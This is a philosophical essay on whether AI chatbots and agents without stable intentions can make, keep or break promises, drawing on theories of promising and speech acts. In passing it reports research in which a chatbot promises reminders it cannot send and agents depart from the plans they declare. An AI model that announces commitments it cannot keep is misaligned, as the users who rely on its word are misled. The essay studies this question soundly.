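# Can an AI system without stable intentions keep or break a promise?

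## What a promise adds to a plan or a forecast

A promise is a commitment by one party, the promisor, to another, the promisee, to do something. The promisor is obliged to do it even after a change of mind, unless the promisee releases the promisor or the promisor has a valid excuse. Failing to do it without release or excuse is a breach. People often promise without using the word "promise", and a sentence such as "I'll be there at nine" may be a promise, a statement of a plan, or only a guess about when the speaker will arrive.

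Chatbots produce such sentences too, and so do AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) begins with a chatbot that tells a user "I will remind you tomorrow". The chatbot runs only when the user writes to it, so no reminder will come. Has it broken a promise? It is tempting to say no, because the chatbot never intended anything and so made no promise, and about as tempting to say yes, because it said it would send a reminder and then did not. Choosing between these answers requires some idea of what promises and intentions are and how they connect.

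### The coach to the demonstration

*A simple theory of promising* (Owens, 2006) uses an example to distinguish promises from similar statements. On Friday, the organiser of a coach to Saturday's anti-war demonstration asks a friend whether to keep a seat for them. The friend thinks the war is wrong, but new information appears in the newspapers every day, and Saturday's might change the friend's mind. The friend answers that this is unlikely and that the organiser can reasonably allocate the seat, but that the final decision is still open. This answer is a prediction, a statement that something will happen. People can make predictions about their own conduct without having decided what to do.

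Even a prediction creates duties. The friend must not mislead, so someone who cares nothing about the war and predicts that they will march just to get rid of the organiser does wrong. The friend also needs decent grounds. Owens imagines a speaker who knows that something amusing usually comes up on Saturday mornings and that he always prefers it to politics. If he ignores this, his forecast is careless. And if Saturday's paper does change the friend's mind, the friend has to warn the organiser, who can then fill the seat. These are the only duties, so a friend who now thinks the war is justified doesn't have to march against it just because they predicted they would.

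Suppose instead that a newspaper strike means there will be no Saturday paper, so the friend decides on Friday and tells the organiser. This is a statement of intention, because the friend reports a decision without undertaking any obligation to carry it out. For Owens, the friend has the same duties here as when giving a forecast. The friend must be honest about the intention and the chances of acting on it, and must warn the organiser if the intention changes.

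A promise also creates a duty to perform. A friend who promises to come has to come, and neither a timely phone call on Saturday morning nor a firm and sincere original intention removes that duty. The clearest evidence of this added duty is the phrase "but I'm not promising". A speaker can say that she has decided to go and that the organiser would be sensible to plan on it, but that she is not promising. The last clause cancels the duty to go and leaves the information intact. Nothing similar works for a forecast, because "I'll be there, but don't count on it" either puzzles the listener or takes back part of the forecast. Speakers have the duties that come with informing people whether they want them or not, but on Owens's account they have a duty to perform only if they mean to take it on.

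A promise therefore differs from a forecast in more than degree of confidence. In another of Owens's examples, someone who will enjoy a party only if an acquaintance stays away asks him for an assurance that he will. The acquaintance replies that he would love to go, but his doctor says a vaccine will keep him in bed for the next 48 hours. This is more reliable than a declared intention, since medical facts are less likely to change than a person's plans. Yet if the doctor is wrong, the acquaintance is free to attend, perhaps after giving some warning. If he had instead given the assurance by declaring an intention to stay away, he might well have been obliged to do so.

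The difference between a promise and a forecast matters for AI systems because reliability is what engineers can most easily measure. A model that does what it says 99 times in 100 is an excellent source of forecasts about itself, but that figure doesn't show whether it has promised anything. Treating what an AI system says about its future as a forecast lowers the standard, but the chatbot that said it would remind the user of an appointment fails the lower standard too. It had no grounds for what it said because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the people who deploy these models give them descriptions of their tools but almost never tell them whether they will run again. It also cannot warn the user on the morning of the appointment, because it is not running then.

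Speaker and listener can also disagree about whether a statement is a promise. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six repeated games in which each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind no one. The mismatch produced payoff gaps in the first round that lasted through all ten. This can happen without any model lying, if one treats another's announced plan as a promise.

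### Intention and its stability

Intending to do something later differs from doing something on purpose now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of a reviewer who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. The most influential account of such intentions, Michael Bratman's (1987), treats them as elements of partial plans, which organise a person's activity over time and with other people. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman uses his own plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday as an example. The plan gives him a problem to solve (how to get to the airport) and rules out some solutions (the afternoon limo, because he is meeting an old friend then). When the time comes, it will normally control what he does. He cannot rely on the plan if he keeps reconsidering whether to fly, because deliberation takes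 time and his spouse has to know when to meet him. So an intention, once formed, resists reconsideration. Bratman calls this resistance stability and counts it as a defining feature of intention.

Stability comes in degrees. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) quotes a passage from Bratman's 1987 book in which one planner reconsiders at the slightest surprise, while a more rigid one does so only for something like an earthquake. Both have intentions, and both can revise them. When it is reasonable to do so is a separate question. Bratman contrasted his view with Donald Davidson's remark that a present intention about the future is like an "interim report" on which action looks best given what the agent now believes. On Davidson's view, an intention does not itself hold the agent to a plan once the agent's beliefs change. Much of what AI agents announce about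 their next steps looks closer to Davidson's account of intention than to Bratman's.

Stability alone does not make a plan a promise. If Bratman canceled his flight on a whim, he might owe his spouse a phone call, but he would not have broken a promise unless he had made one.

### How an AI system can fail to have stable intentions

Some systems recompute their plan at every step. Such an agent takes an action, reads the result, and chooses its next action based on everything on the record so far. The plan it announced at the start is part of that record, but may carry no special weight. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) considers the possibility that an agent declares one plan and deviates from it during execution. The agent may well have had a plan when it announced one, but it does not leave that plan alone by default.

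Other systems retain nothing between runs. The simplest setup that Tang and colleagues tested is a chat assistant without tools, which does not remember past conversations and cannot act after the current one ends. Its old plan is lost rather than replaced by a rival plan. If the user comes back next week, the system that answers has no record of what it said unless someone supplies it.

The remaining kind of instability comes from how language models produce text. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, or pieces of words, and the software draws from them at random. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws vary. The system may therefore accept a request once and decline the same request another time. Tang and colleagues ran their main experiment at a temperature of 0.7 and sampled one response per request and condition. Their results therefore show how often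 models make promises they cannot keep, but not how often a model that made a given promise would make it again if the same request were rerun.

Resampling is the most unsettling of these, I think many readers will feel, because it casts doubt on the moment of speaking itself.

An agent that replans had an answer and later departed from it, but if a system might as easily have said the opposite, it is hard to say that it had a settled answer at all. Yet a person who wavered all week might also have said no on another day, and her friends still hold her to her yes. On this view, the other answers the system might have given matter less than whether the answer it did give governs what it does next, which depends on replanning and memory. A single system can have problems with replanning, memory and variable answers at once.

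### Two arguments

The case against AI promises starts from the premise that to promise is to give someone a settled purpose to rely on. A purpose counts as settled only if it normally lasts until the time for action. On this view, a system that replans, forgets or answers differently each time it is sampled has no such purpose, so it promises nothing, whatever words it uses, and has nothing to keep or break. The first premise has a long history. Thomas Aquinas, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), held that a promise comes from a purpose to do something, and that a purpose presupposes deliberation.

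As it stands, this argument proves too much, because it also applies to a swindler who promises to repay a loan with no intention of repaying it, and he still owes the money. On Owens's account, the promisor has to intend to take on the obligation, rather than to do what was promised. The swindler does intend to take it on, because that is how he deceives. A defender of the argument can adopt this account and say that an AI system also lacks the intention to bind itself. That is a better argument, but it no longer depends on stability, because the intention to bind oneself has to exist only when the words are spoken. The obligation remains even if the promisor has forgotten the promise by evening.

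The opposing argument starts from the fact that people change their minds. In *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, Seana Shiffrin (2007) imagines two friends who can honestly state their intentions but cannot bind themselves. One badly wants to move to a certain city, but only if the other comes too. He is leaning towards coming, but he has attractive alternatives and will know more nearer the time. She can only hope he will come. She may put off preparing for the move, offer favours to make it more appealing, or keep arguing after he has had enough, and each of these strains the friendship. A promise would settle the matter, because in making it he would give up his right to decide on the merits of the move alone. Hannah Arendt makes the point on a larger scale in *The Human Condition*, where promising is the remedy for the unpredictability of human action and creates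 "islands of security" in an uncertain future. If promises serve this purpose, people need them precisely from agents that waver.

Owens thinks people want the right to decide what another person does even when they are confident of the outcome, so he would reject the suggestion that promises matter only where plans are unreliable. The more serious difficulty is that someone may be unable to make a promise even when others need one from them. Shiffrin's wavering friend can keep his word because he will remember it next spring and can give it more weight than his latest view of the alternatives. If he forgot the promise, or reassessed it from scratch every morning along with everything else, the keen friend could again only hope that he would follow through.

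The two arguments concern different times. The appeal to settled purpose concerns what a system needs when it makes a promise, and the lying promise shows that it doesn't need a plan to perform. The appeal to changing minds concerns the period between making the promise and acting on it. This appeal works only if something from the time of the promise lasts through that period and still influences what the system does at the end.

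### What it could mean for such a promise to be meaningful

Someone who asks whether an AI system's promise means anything may only want to know whether the words "kept" and "broken" apply to it. They apply if there is a statement that specifies what the system is to do and by when, and a record of what happened. Tang and colleagues cover the statement by defining a commitment as who owes which action to whom, on what condition and within what time. They do not ask what went on inside the model. They ask whether the system could keep the promise at all, and they judge this from its turn in the conversation and the way its developers set it up, without waiting for the outcome. If the system could keep the promise, the record shows whether it did, for example whether a promised reminder arrived.

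A more demanding reading is that the norm of keeping promises changes what the system does. An experiment can provide direct evidence by comparing how a system behaves when it faces the same choice with and without an earlier promise. If its behaviour is the same in both conditions, the promise had no effect, even if the system did what it had said it would do.

On the most demanding reading, the system itself owes the act, so the promisee has a complaint against it and can blame it for failing. People who call a chatbot's promise empty often have this reading in mind. They could be right even if others are also right that the chatbot obviously broke its promise, since the others may mean only that the reminder never came.

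One of these senses can apply without the others. A developer could write an agent that checks a list of its past undertakings before every action. The norm would then alter what the agent does, but it would still be odd to resent the agent for a slip. Shiffrin discusses a reverse case, in which a borrower with a poor record sincerely promises to repay a loan, though the lender does not expect to be repaid. The borrower still owes the money, however little the promise turns out to affect his conduct. The later sections consider each of the three senses separately for AI systems, since evidence that settles whether one applies can leave the others open.

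## Choosing a standard: what promising requires of the promisor

Philosophers disagree about what must be true of a person for their promise to create an obligation, and an agent that keeps changing its plans could meet some of their proposed conditions far more easily than others. The debate uses two standards. A promise is valid if it creates an obligation, and sincere if the promisor has the state of mind that promising conveys. A swindler who promises to repay a loan with no intention of doing so makes a valid but insincere promise.

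Liberman's *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* (2015) sets fairly undemanding conditions for a valid promise. Promisors must be capable of some rational thought, know what they are doing, believe that the act is at least partly within their control, and be free from coercion. Someone who mumbles a promise to make pancakes while asleep hasn't promised anything, and neither has a diver who promises in mid-air to hit the water. A weightier duty can still override a valid promise. A person who misses drinks with a friend to drive an injured cyclist to hospital does the right thing, but owes the friend an explanation.

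### The intention to perform

John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969) gives the best-known list of conditions for promising. The speaker says he will do some future act. The hearer would rather he did it than not, which separates a promise from a threat, and it isn't obvious to both of them that he would do it anyway. The speaker intends his words to place him under an obligation to do it (the essential condition), and he intends to do it (the sincerity condition).

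That list describes only sincere promises, and Searle knew that liars make promises too. Later in the book he relaxed the sincerity condition, so that the speaker need only intend his words to make him responsible for intending to do the act. A liar meets this condition because he takes responsibility for an intention he doesn't have. The change also explains why "I promise to come, but I don't intend to" sounds odd, since the speaker accepts this responsibility and then refuses it.

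Even the original condition requires little stability. The speaker must have the intention while speaking, but it need not last for any minimum time, so an agent that replaces its plan a minute later could meet the condition. Liberman describes a compulsive book collector who borrows a book, promises to return it within six months and means to do so, though she knows from experience that nine times out of ten she changes her mind when the time comes. Her promise is sincere, but unless she warns the lender it is also deceptive, since promising implies that she is likely to return the book. An agent that often replans may likewise promise sincerely and still do wrong by letting the other party assume that its plans last.

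Beddor, in *Moorean Promises*, thinks that an intention to perform is too weak a requirement. His opening example is a neighbour who promises to walk your dog and adds that he doesn't know whether he will. The remark is absurd, and a missing intention can't explain why, because people can reasonably intend to do things they aren't sure they will manage. Beddor concludes that one ought to promise only what one knows one will do. He finds the same rule in the negotiations of February 1973, when Lê Đức Thọ pressed Henry Kissinger to promise faster landmine removal and Kissinger answered, "I can't promise what I don't know."

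A promise that violates this norm is still a promise, so Beddor's proposal is about when an agent should promise and doesn't settle whether it can. An agent that reconsiders its plans at every step will often not know what it is going to do, and in those cases it should not promise. But it could satisfy the norm without a lasting intention if it knew it would arrive at the same plan each time, as a calculator gives the same sum without storing the previous result.

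The norm may be too strict for people. *The Promising Puzzle* points to promises to stay faithful, be on time or quit smoking. People make these promises despite evidence of a significant chance that they will fail, and they are some of the most important promises anyone makes. Beddor can say that such promises bind even if they are faulty, but it is hard to accept that most couples do something wrong when they exchange vows.

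### Promising without intending to perform

Owens (2008), in *Promising without intending*, rejects the sincerity condition. He argues that a promise need only communicate the intention to undertake an obligation to perform, so someone can promise sincerely without intending to perform. He compares promising with giving and commanding. On his view, a person can sincerely give away a car that they expect thieves to take soon afterwards, because giving only requires the giver to hand over ownership.

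Liberman supports this with four cases. In the first, a proud man who is short of money borrows from his rich friend Janet and promises to repay her. Both know that she will never ask, and he isn't sure he could repay her if she did. He accepts the debt without intending to pay it.

In another case, an editor asks a sought-after academic for an essay within six months. He requires a promise from every contributor, but he plans to extend the deadline if she is late, and she knows it. She commits to six months like everyone else, says she is sure he won't hold her to it, and adds, "we will see how things are in six months time." Owens thinks she behaves badly but not insincerely.

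In another example, a neighbour asks the owner of a filthy car to promise to wash it. The neighbour expects him to fail and wants to feel superior to him. The owner replies that he promises to wash it but isn't going to. Owens considers this open contempt, which is a different wrong from insincerity.

The last case is a smoker who loves smoking too much to form an intention to quit. But he usually keeps his word, so he promises his spouse that he will quit, hoping the promise will get him to do what he can't yet bring himself to intend.

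Liberman objects that Owens confuses sincerity with not deceiving anyone. She imagines a compulsive liar in therapy whose landlord asks about the rent. He says that the check is in the mail, and adds that the landlord knows he is a liar. He deceives nobody, but his assertion is still insincere because he doesn't believe it. Similarly, the car owner can be open about his plans and still promise insincerely. Liberman also doubts the case of the academic. The editor wants to treat the academic like the other contributors, who agreed to deliver their essays and not just to be under an obligation to deliver them.

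The comparison with the liar suits the car owner, but it doesn't settle the dispute. It works only if a promise conveys an intention to perform, as an assertion conveys a belief, and Owens denies this. The smoker is harder to dismiss because he takes nothing back. He wants the promise to succeed and has chosen it as the means. Liberman's objection concerns sincerity, so even if she is right, all four people could still owe what they promised.

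An agent that never forms lasting intentions could easily take the place of Janet's borrower. He has no plan to repay, and if Janet never asks, he doesn't have to keep anything in mind. If she does ask, she reminds him of the promise, and he only has to recognise the debt. The academic's "we will see" comes close to describing how a replanning agent treats every task. Her remark is harmless only because the editor already expects to move the deadline. The same attitude would serve a user badly if they needed the essay on the agreed day, especially if the agent didn't tell them about it.

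The car owner is the wrong kind of example because he has a stable intention never to wash the car. An agent without lasting intentions could not hold that intention, but it could make the same promise with no plan either way.

The smoker's promise requires the most of the agent. It works only if having promised still influences him tomorrow, when someone offers him a cigarette. His promises must affect what he does, and he needs some reason to believe that they do, but he doesn't need an intention to quit. An agent whose earlier words made no difference to its later choices could not sincerely promise in this way, because promising would not help it do what it promised.

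### Can anyone promise by accident?

Owens doesn't require promisors to intend to perform, but he does require them to intend to take on the obligation. In his earlier paper, he infers that nobody can promise by accident, although people can accidentally take on the duties that come with assertions. For example, a speaker who makes wild claims to listeners he knows won't believe him still wrongs more trusting people who overhear him, if he should have realised that they would. Pratt (2014), in *Some Features of Promises and Their Obligations*, similarly holds that a speaker promises only by communicating an intention to undertake an obligation, and that nobody can acquire the obligations typical of promises in any other way.

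The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah disagreed, holding that a promise is valid whenever the promisor behaves, even by accident, in a way that others can reasonably take to show an intention to bind himself. Owens replies with a case from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes through a marriage ceremony with an old flame, thinking it is a rehearsal and she is standing in for the fiancée he will marry the next day. He has done everything that would normally show an intention to marry the old flame, yet surely he doesn't have to give up his fiancée.

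The example is persuasive partly because the man's mistake is innocent. It would be less persuasive if he had carelessly ignored the invitations and the registrar, and Owens himself says the verdict is especially obvious where there was no negligence. Atiyah's rule also protects people who can go only by what a speaker says and does. Owens can partly protect them with the ordinary duties of someone who gives information, under which a careless speaker may owe a warning or some compensation.

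Other critics say that even a deliberate promisor need not aim to take on an obligation. In an example Liberman takes from Thomas Pink, a worried patient begs a doctor to promise to be present at an operation. The doctor wants to reassure the patient that he will be there, and perhaps neither is thinking about the doctor's duties. A defender of Owens could answer that the promise reassures the patient only because it obliges the doctor. Liberman therefore adds a case in which two people are trying to rebuild trust. One makes the other a trivial promise, to wear a red tie on Friday, and the exercise would fail if he wore it only out of moral duty. She also imagines a man who believes in no moral obligations. He finds promising useful, so whenever he promises to finish a referee's report by the weekend, he firmly resolves to do it.

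These examples may weaken Owens's theory, but they don't help an agent without stable intentions. The doctor, the man with the tie and the referee all intend to do what they promise, and the referee has resolved to do it. Liberman doesn't require an intention to bind oneself, but he does require an intention to perform. Only Atiyah's rule requires neither, since it depends on the speaker's conduct. *Knotty Promises* may provide another exception, since it argues that people can make binding promises, or something very like them, without intending to communicate what they are promising.

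### Promising as a power

David Hume found it absurd that meaning to take on an obligation could be enough to create one. He compared the idea to transubstantiation, in which a form of words and an intention change the nature of an object. Modern defenders of the idea answer that promising is a normative power, an ability to change what people owe one another by communicating the intention to change it. Ronquist's *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking* quotes Joseph Raz's 1977 definition, which adds that promising gives the other person a right to performance.

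Raz thinks that people have this power because having it is valuable to them. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises, he compares promises with decisions. Both open up some options by closing others, and promises do this for people who want to cooperate and depend on each other. An obvious objection is that the value of a power doesn't show that people have it. Shiffrin replies by pointing to consent, which hardly anyone finds mysterious. A patient can make it permissible for a doctor to examine her simply by expressing her will. Shiffrin says that autonomy would be impoverished if people controlled their own bodies but couldn't permit a friend or a dentist to come near them. She argues that good relationships similarly need the power to promise.

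Owens bases the power on people's wish to have the right to decide what someone else does, which he calls their authority interest. If a colleague promises you a lift home, you may insist on it even when the walk would do you good. Pink's doctor suggests the objection that most people in your position want the lift and care little about authority over the driver. Owens answers with a driver who happily says he intends to take you home but hates to be bound. If you extracted a promise, he might resent it enough to break it at the first small obstacle. The driver cares who has the right to decide, apart from what he ends up doing, and Owens thinks promisees care about this too.

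On the power theories, a promisor can make a promise without a settled plan to keep it. But when the promise falls due, the promisor must be able to treat the promisee's claim as a reason to act, and as more than one preference among many. Raz describes promises as creating exclusionary reasons, which are reasons to disregard certain other considerations. A driver who weighed your claim each time along with the traffic, the weather and his mood would not be treating the promise as an exclusionary reason.

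Shiffrin argues that people who have broken their word can still make binding promises, because otherwise they could not show that they had changed or practise keeping their word until they became good at it. On this view, a poor record doesn't prevent an AI system from promising. But practice improves a promisor only if its effects last until the next promise, so a system that keeps nothing between runs cannot reform this way unless someone retrains it or gives it a record of earlier runs. Her argument also concerns autonomous agents who can have relationships of equal respect, and applying it to an AI system requires the large assumption that the system is such an agent.

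### Promising as giving assurance

T. M. Scanlon's theory begins with the promisee's expectations. His Principle F, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in full, applies when one person deliberately leads another to expect that he will do something, knowing that the other wants to be assured of it. He must also aim to give this assurance and have good reason to believe that he has given it, and each must know what the other knows and intends. If these conditions are met, he must do the thing unless the other consents to his not doing it or there is some special justification. For Scanlon, this obligation follows from a more general duty not to manipulate people unfairly.

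The main objection to Scanlon's theory is that it is circular. If a stranger promises to return your bicycle, you may expect it back because the stranger is obliged to return it. But on Scanlon's view, the stranger is obliged only because you expect it back. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace raise this objection and propose a mixed theory, in which a social practice of promising gives people their initial reason to expect performance. Beddor instead argues that if people should promise only what they know they will do, a listener may normally presume that the promisor knows they will perform. That presumption supports an expectation without relying on an obligation.

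Neither repair explains promises that raise no expectations. When the driver who hates to be bound promises a lift, both parties may know that the promise makes the lift less likely. In an example from Shiffrin, Harold gets a friend to promise not to tell his new colleagues about an embarrassing incident, then tells her he is sure she will gossip anyway. She still has to keep the secret. Scanlon discusses a similar case, in which a lender no longer believes the borrower, and argues that the borrower should repay out of gratitude. Shiffrin doubts this, since returning a gift is usually an odd way to show gratitude, and the lender may have said plainly that the money was a loan.

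Scanlon's theory makes apparent stability more important than real stability when a promise is made. Principle F requires the promisee to have come to expect performance, but it does not require the promisor to intend to perform. Suppose an assistant that constantly replans tells two people it will file a document on Thursday. One knows how it works and expects nothing, while the other trusts it completely. If the assistant can have obligations, it owes the filing to the trusting person and perhaps nothing to the informed one, although it said the same thing to both. This is hard to accept as an account of who was promised what, but it does identify a real wrong in encouraging trust that the assistant's way of working can't support.

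### Promising as a practice

Hume thought that promises make no sense without a human convention. As Owens explains, Hume saw people as naturally selfish and unwilling to rely on one another's gratitude, so someone who helps a neighbour today needs assurance of getting help in return. A practice of keeping promises provides that assurance, and everyone gains from it. People first keep their word out of self-interest, and later come to feel that breaking it is wrong. Hume also said that someone who makes a promise is in effect expressing a resolution to perform, so on his account a promise at least looks like the announcement of a firm plan.

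John Rawls compared promises to home runs, which exist only because baseball has rules. The central rule of the practice of promising is that someone who says "I promise to do X" in the right circumstances is to do X, unless certain excuses apply. Rawls required the promise to be voluntary and deliberate. If the practice is just and a person has willingly taken its benefits, fairness requires that person to follow the rule. Someone who breaks it benefits from everyone else's good faith without doing their own part.

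Scanlon's best-known objection to the practice view is that it misidentifies the victim. When you break a promise to a friend, you wrong the friend far more than you wrong other people who rely on promising. He also describes two strangers from different societies on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's hunting weapon on their side. They promise to exchange the weapons, although they share no practice of promising. Kolodny and Wallace's mixed theory is partly a reply to the first objection. It uses the practice to explain the obligation and the broken trust to explain why the friend in particular is wronged. It explains the strangers' case less well because they have no shared practice to ground the obligation.

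At the start, a practice theory requires almost nothing of a promisor's intentions beyond the deliberate use of certain words. It requires more later, since Hume's promisor cares about reputation or has learned to feel a duty to keep promises. Liberman (2020) points out in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* that reputation alone won't restrain a traveller who borrows money in a remote town and disappears. An AI system that starts every conversation afresh is in some ways like the traveller, though the company that runs it has a reputation to lose. Rawls's theory raises a further doubt because it isn't clear that the system itself ever accepts benefits from the practice of promising.

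### Promising together

For Margaret Gilbert, a promise is something two people do jointly. Each openly expresses readiness to commit them both to a plan in which the promisor does a certain thing. Once both know this has happened, they are jointly committed. Gilbert insists, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that this joint commitment isn't made up of two personal commitments. This matters for stability because a person who has merely decided to do something can drop the decision alone, but on Gilbert's theory neither party can end a joint commitment without the other.

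Gilbert's theory seems to require too much of promisees. Shiffrin argues that the two parties to a promise need not share an end, and in Owens's example their aims conflict. An unpleasant neighbour asks a car owner to promise to wash the car because he wants to see the owner break the promise. Gilbert can reply that people commit themselves through what they openly express, whatever they privately hope. The neighbour would then be jointly committed with the owner to a clean car, and would act against that commitment if he hid the bucket to prevent the washing.

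That reply also helps the case for agents with unstable intentions, because the commitment depends on an open exchange and can survive a change of mind. But Gilbert says that each party is committed to do what he can to fulfil it together with the other. An agent that couldn't later recognise the commitment, or couldn't act differently because of it, couldn't do its part.

### How a past promise moves someone

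All these theories describe promisors who can later act because they promised. For Hume, the sense of duty is the only motive people have for keeping promises as such. Scanlon's promisor makes clear to the other person that he takes seriously the wrong of not turning up, and Owens's passenger wants the driver to respect the authority that the promise gave her. Under Atiyah's rule, outward conduct determines whether there is a promise, but someone who promises by accident still has to respond to the result.

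People can have the capacity to understand a commitment and act because of it, yet fail to use it. An unreliable borrower usually spends the money on something else, but he can still understand that he owes it and repay it because he said he would. A toddler who "promises" to be home by five can't do this yet. A machine whose conduct never depended on what it had said would be closer to the toddler than to the borrower.

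There is a good case that this capacity is itself a stable intention. The smoker can rely on his promise only because he has a settled policy of keeping his word, and Bratman himself counts policies as general intentions. The policy stays in place from the promise until the time for action and keeps him from deciding anew about each cigarette. Liberman goes further, saying that each promise expresses a resolution, an intention that the promisor is serious about sticking to even when she doesn't feel like it. In her later article, she argues that publicly expressing a resolution commits people to acting on it even if they never formed one. If this is right, an agent without any stable intentions can make binding promises, as liars do, but cannot be the kind of promisor on whom the practice of promising depends.

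The opposing case starts with someone who has completely forgotten a promise. She finds a note in her own handwriting promising to lend a neighbour her ladder this weekend, and she takes the ladder round. Her intention to lend it, if she ever had one, was gone. She learned from the note what she had promised, and she was still the sort of person who acts on promises. People respond to many reasons without a prior intention. Someone who sees a stranger drop a wallet returns it without having planned beforehand to return wallets. An agent that replans from scratch could do the same with a promise, provided that the promise is among the facts it considers and carries enough weight each time it replans.

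I think the forgotten ladder shows that the intention to do the particular act doesn't have to last, but the weight the promisor gives to having promised does. Whether to call this steady weighting a policy, and so an intention, is less important. In people it may come from upbringing as much as from any decision, and they don't usually complete or reconsider it as they do a plan to fly home on Sunday. Those who want to reserve the word "intention" for such plans can say that a promisor needs a stable disposition instead, but they should then accept that an agent with no stable plans may still have that disposition.

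The theories differ in how much stability they ask for at each stage.

| Theory | When the promise is made | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | For sincerity, an intention to perform, however brief; for an insincere promise, only acceptance of responsibility for having one | Not specified |
| Raz and Owens | An intention to take on the obligation, with no plan to perform | A steady readiness to treat the promisee's claim as overriding ordinary preferences |
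| Shiffrin | The same, from an autonomous agent, even one with a poor record | Enough constancy to put the promise above a later view of the merits |
| Scanlon | Enough apparent stability for the promisee to expect performance | Readiness to perform despite a change of mind |
| Hume and Rawls | Deliberate use of the practice's words | A lasting concern for reputation, or a settled sense of duty or fairness |
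| Gilbert | An open expression of readiness | The ability to act on a commitment that one party cannot end alone |
| Atiyah | None; conduct that looks like self-binding is enough | The ability to respond to the obligation |
| Liberman | For sincerity, a resolution to perform | Sticking to the resolution against contrary inclination |

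## Deciding whether an AI system's words were a promise, and whose

Theories of promising usually assume that someone has spoken and that everyone can tell who it was. Both assumptions are open to doubt when the words come from an AI system. Philosophers call promises, statements, orders and apologies speech acts, things people do by saying something. Most of the debate about whether chatbots can perform speech acts is about statements, or assertions, and its arguments need some adjustment before they apply to promises.

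### Whether the system performed a speech act

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for making assertions. A speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function (roughly, the function of being true or informative), and the agents the speaker deals with must be able to sanction it. If a language model has only learned to predict likely text, its outputs have no descriptive function. The outputs of models trained further to give correct answers may have one, but Butlin and Viebahn think nobody can sanction these models.

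According to Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024), sanctioning a speaker involves listeners tracking the speaker's credibility, the speaker being sensitive to this, and the loss of credibility being bad for the speaker. Users can track a chatbot's reliability, and training on human ratings arguably makes it sensitive to their opinion. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that today's chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so losing credibility isn't bad for them. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself, but it's implausible that the users have sanctioned it.

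Neither requirement fits promising as it stands. An assertion is supposed to describe the world correctly, but someone who makes a promise is supposed to act so that it comes true. Training a model to state facts correctly doesn't give its outputs the function of guiding what it does later. At most, it makes "I will remind you tomorrow" a more accurate forecast, or teaches the model not to write the sentence when it can't send reminders. That function might come from training that rewards an agent for doing on Thursday what it told someone on Monday it would do.

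It is also less clear that a promisor must be open to sanction. Liberman's traveller, who disappears with borrowed money, escapes every sanction but still owes the money. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that a sanction could still harm the traveller's interests, even if nobody catches him. The disagreement would then be about whether an AI system has interests, and a long record of kept promises wouldn't settle that.

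*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) counts a promise as valid if the speaker honours it. It concludes that a chatbot's promise to help if your bicycle breaks down seems destined to fail if the chatbot can't understand or carry out the commitment. This standard tests whether the speaker kept a promise, but it can't show whether they made one, because a friend who promises to help with the bicycle and then doesn't has still made a promise.

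Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are capable of "proto-assertion", an intermediate category they prefer to a yes-or-no answer about assertion. Their example is a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!". The toddler has some of the abilities that assertion requires, some of them only in part. They think chatbots have different strengths from a toddler's. Chatbots switch between stating, asking and pretending, and they defend and retract their statements much as people do, but they may lack understanding, beliefs and intentions, an ability to reason about other minds, and accountability.

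Part of Williams and Bayne's evidence comes from research on what happens inside the models. Researchers have found patterns of internal activity that track whether a statement is true, and by altering that activity they made models treat false statements as true. Other researchers found "function vectors", compact internal representations of a task such as translating into Spanish, which they could use to start or interrupt the task. Williams and Bayne suggest that function vectors may guide action somewhat as intentions do. If so, they are more like the intention with which someone is acting now than a settled plan to do something later.

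It is harder to say what a proto-promise would be. Williams and Bayne quote Green and Michel (2022), who doubt that anything can be partly a speech act and list promising among their "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". A promisee wants to know whether she has a claim on the speaker, and half a claim isn't much use to her. But the comparison with children still helps. When a three-year-old promises to put the toys away, parents remind the child, praise the child for doing it, and do it themselves if the child forgets. They treat the promise as practice and wouldn't rely on it if they needed the toys put away by a certain time. If AI systems make proto-promises, someone else similarly has to be responsible for seeing that they are kept.

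Tiehen's *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) rejects even this limited form of speech. Tiehen starts from computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that no system can learn what causes what from statistical patterns alone. For example, church records from Murcia in Spain show that the chance of rain was 71% higher on days that followed, within a month, the local church's prayers for rain. The pattern alone can't show whether prayers bring rain or whether droughts lead both to prayers and, later, to rain. Tiehen concludes that language models, which learn from patterns in text, don't understand causes. He also holds that understanding minds requires understanding causes, such as how a belief and a desire together produce an action, so models lack what psychologists call a theory of mind. On the accounts of assertion he relies on, someone who asserts that it is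 raining intends the listener to believe it, partly by recognising that intention. A speaker without a theory of mind can't form this intention.

If Tiehen's argument works for assertion, it works at least as well for promising. On Owens's account, a promisor communicates an intention to take on an obligation, so the promisor needs some idea of what the other person will understand. A model couldn't make a lying promise either, because a swindler has to want his victim to believe him. Tiehen takes no position on whether models can have other kinds of intentions, so evidence that an agent makes plans wouldn't refute him.

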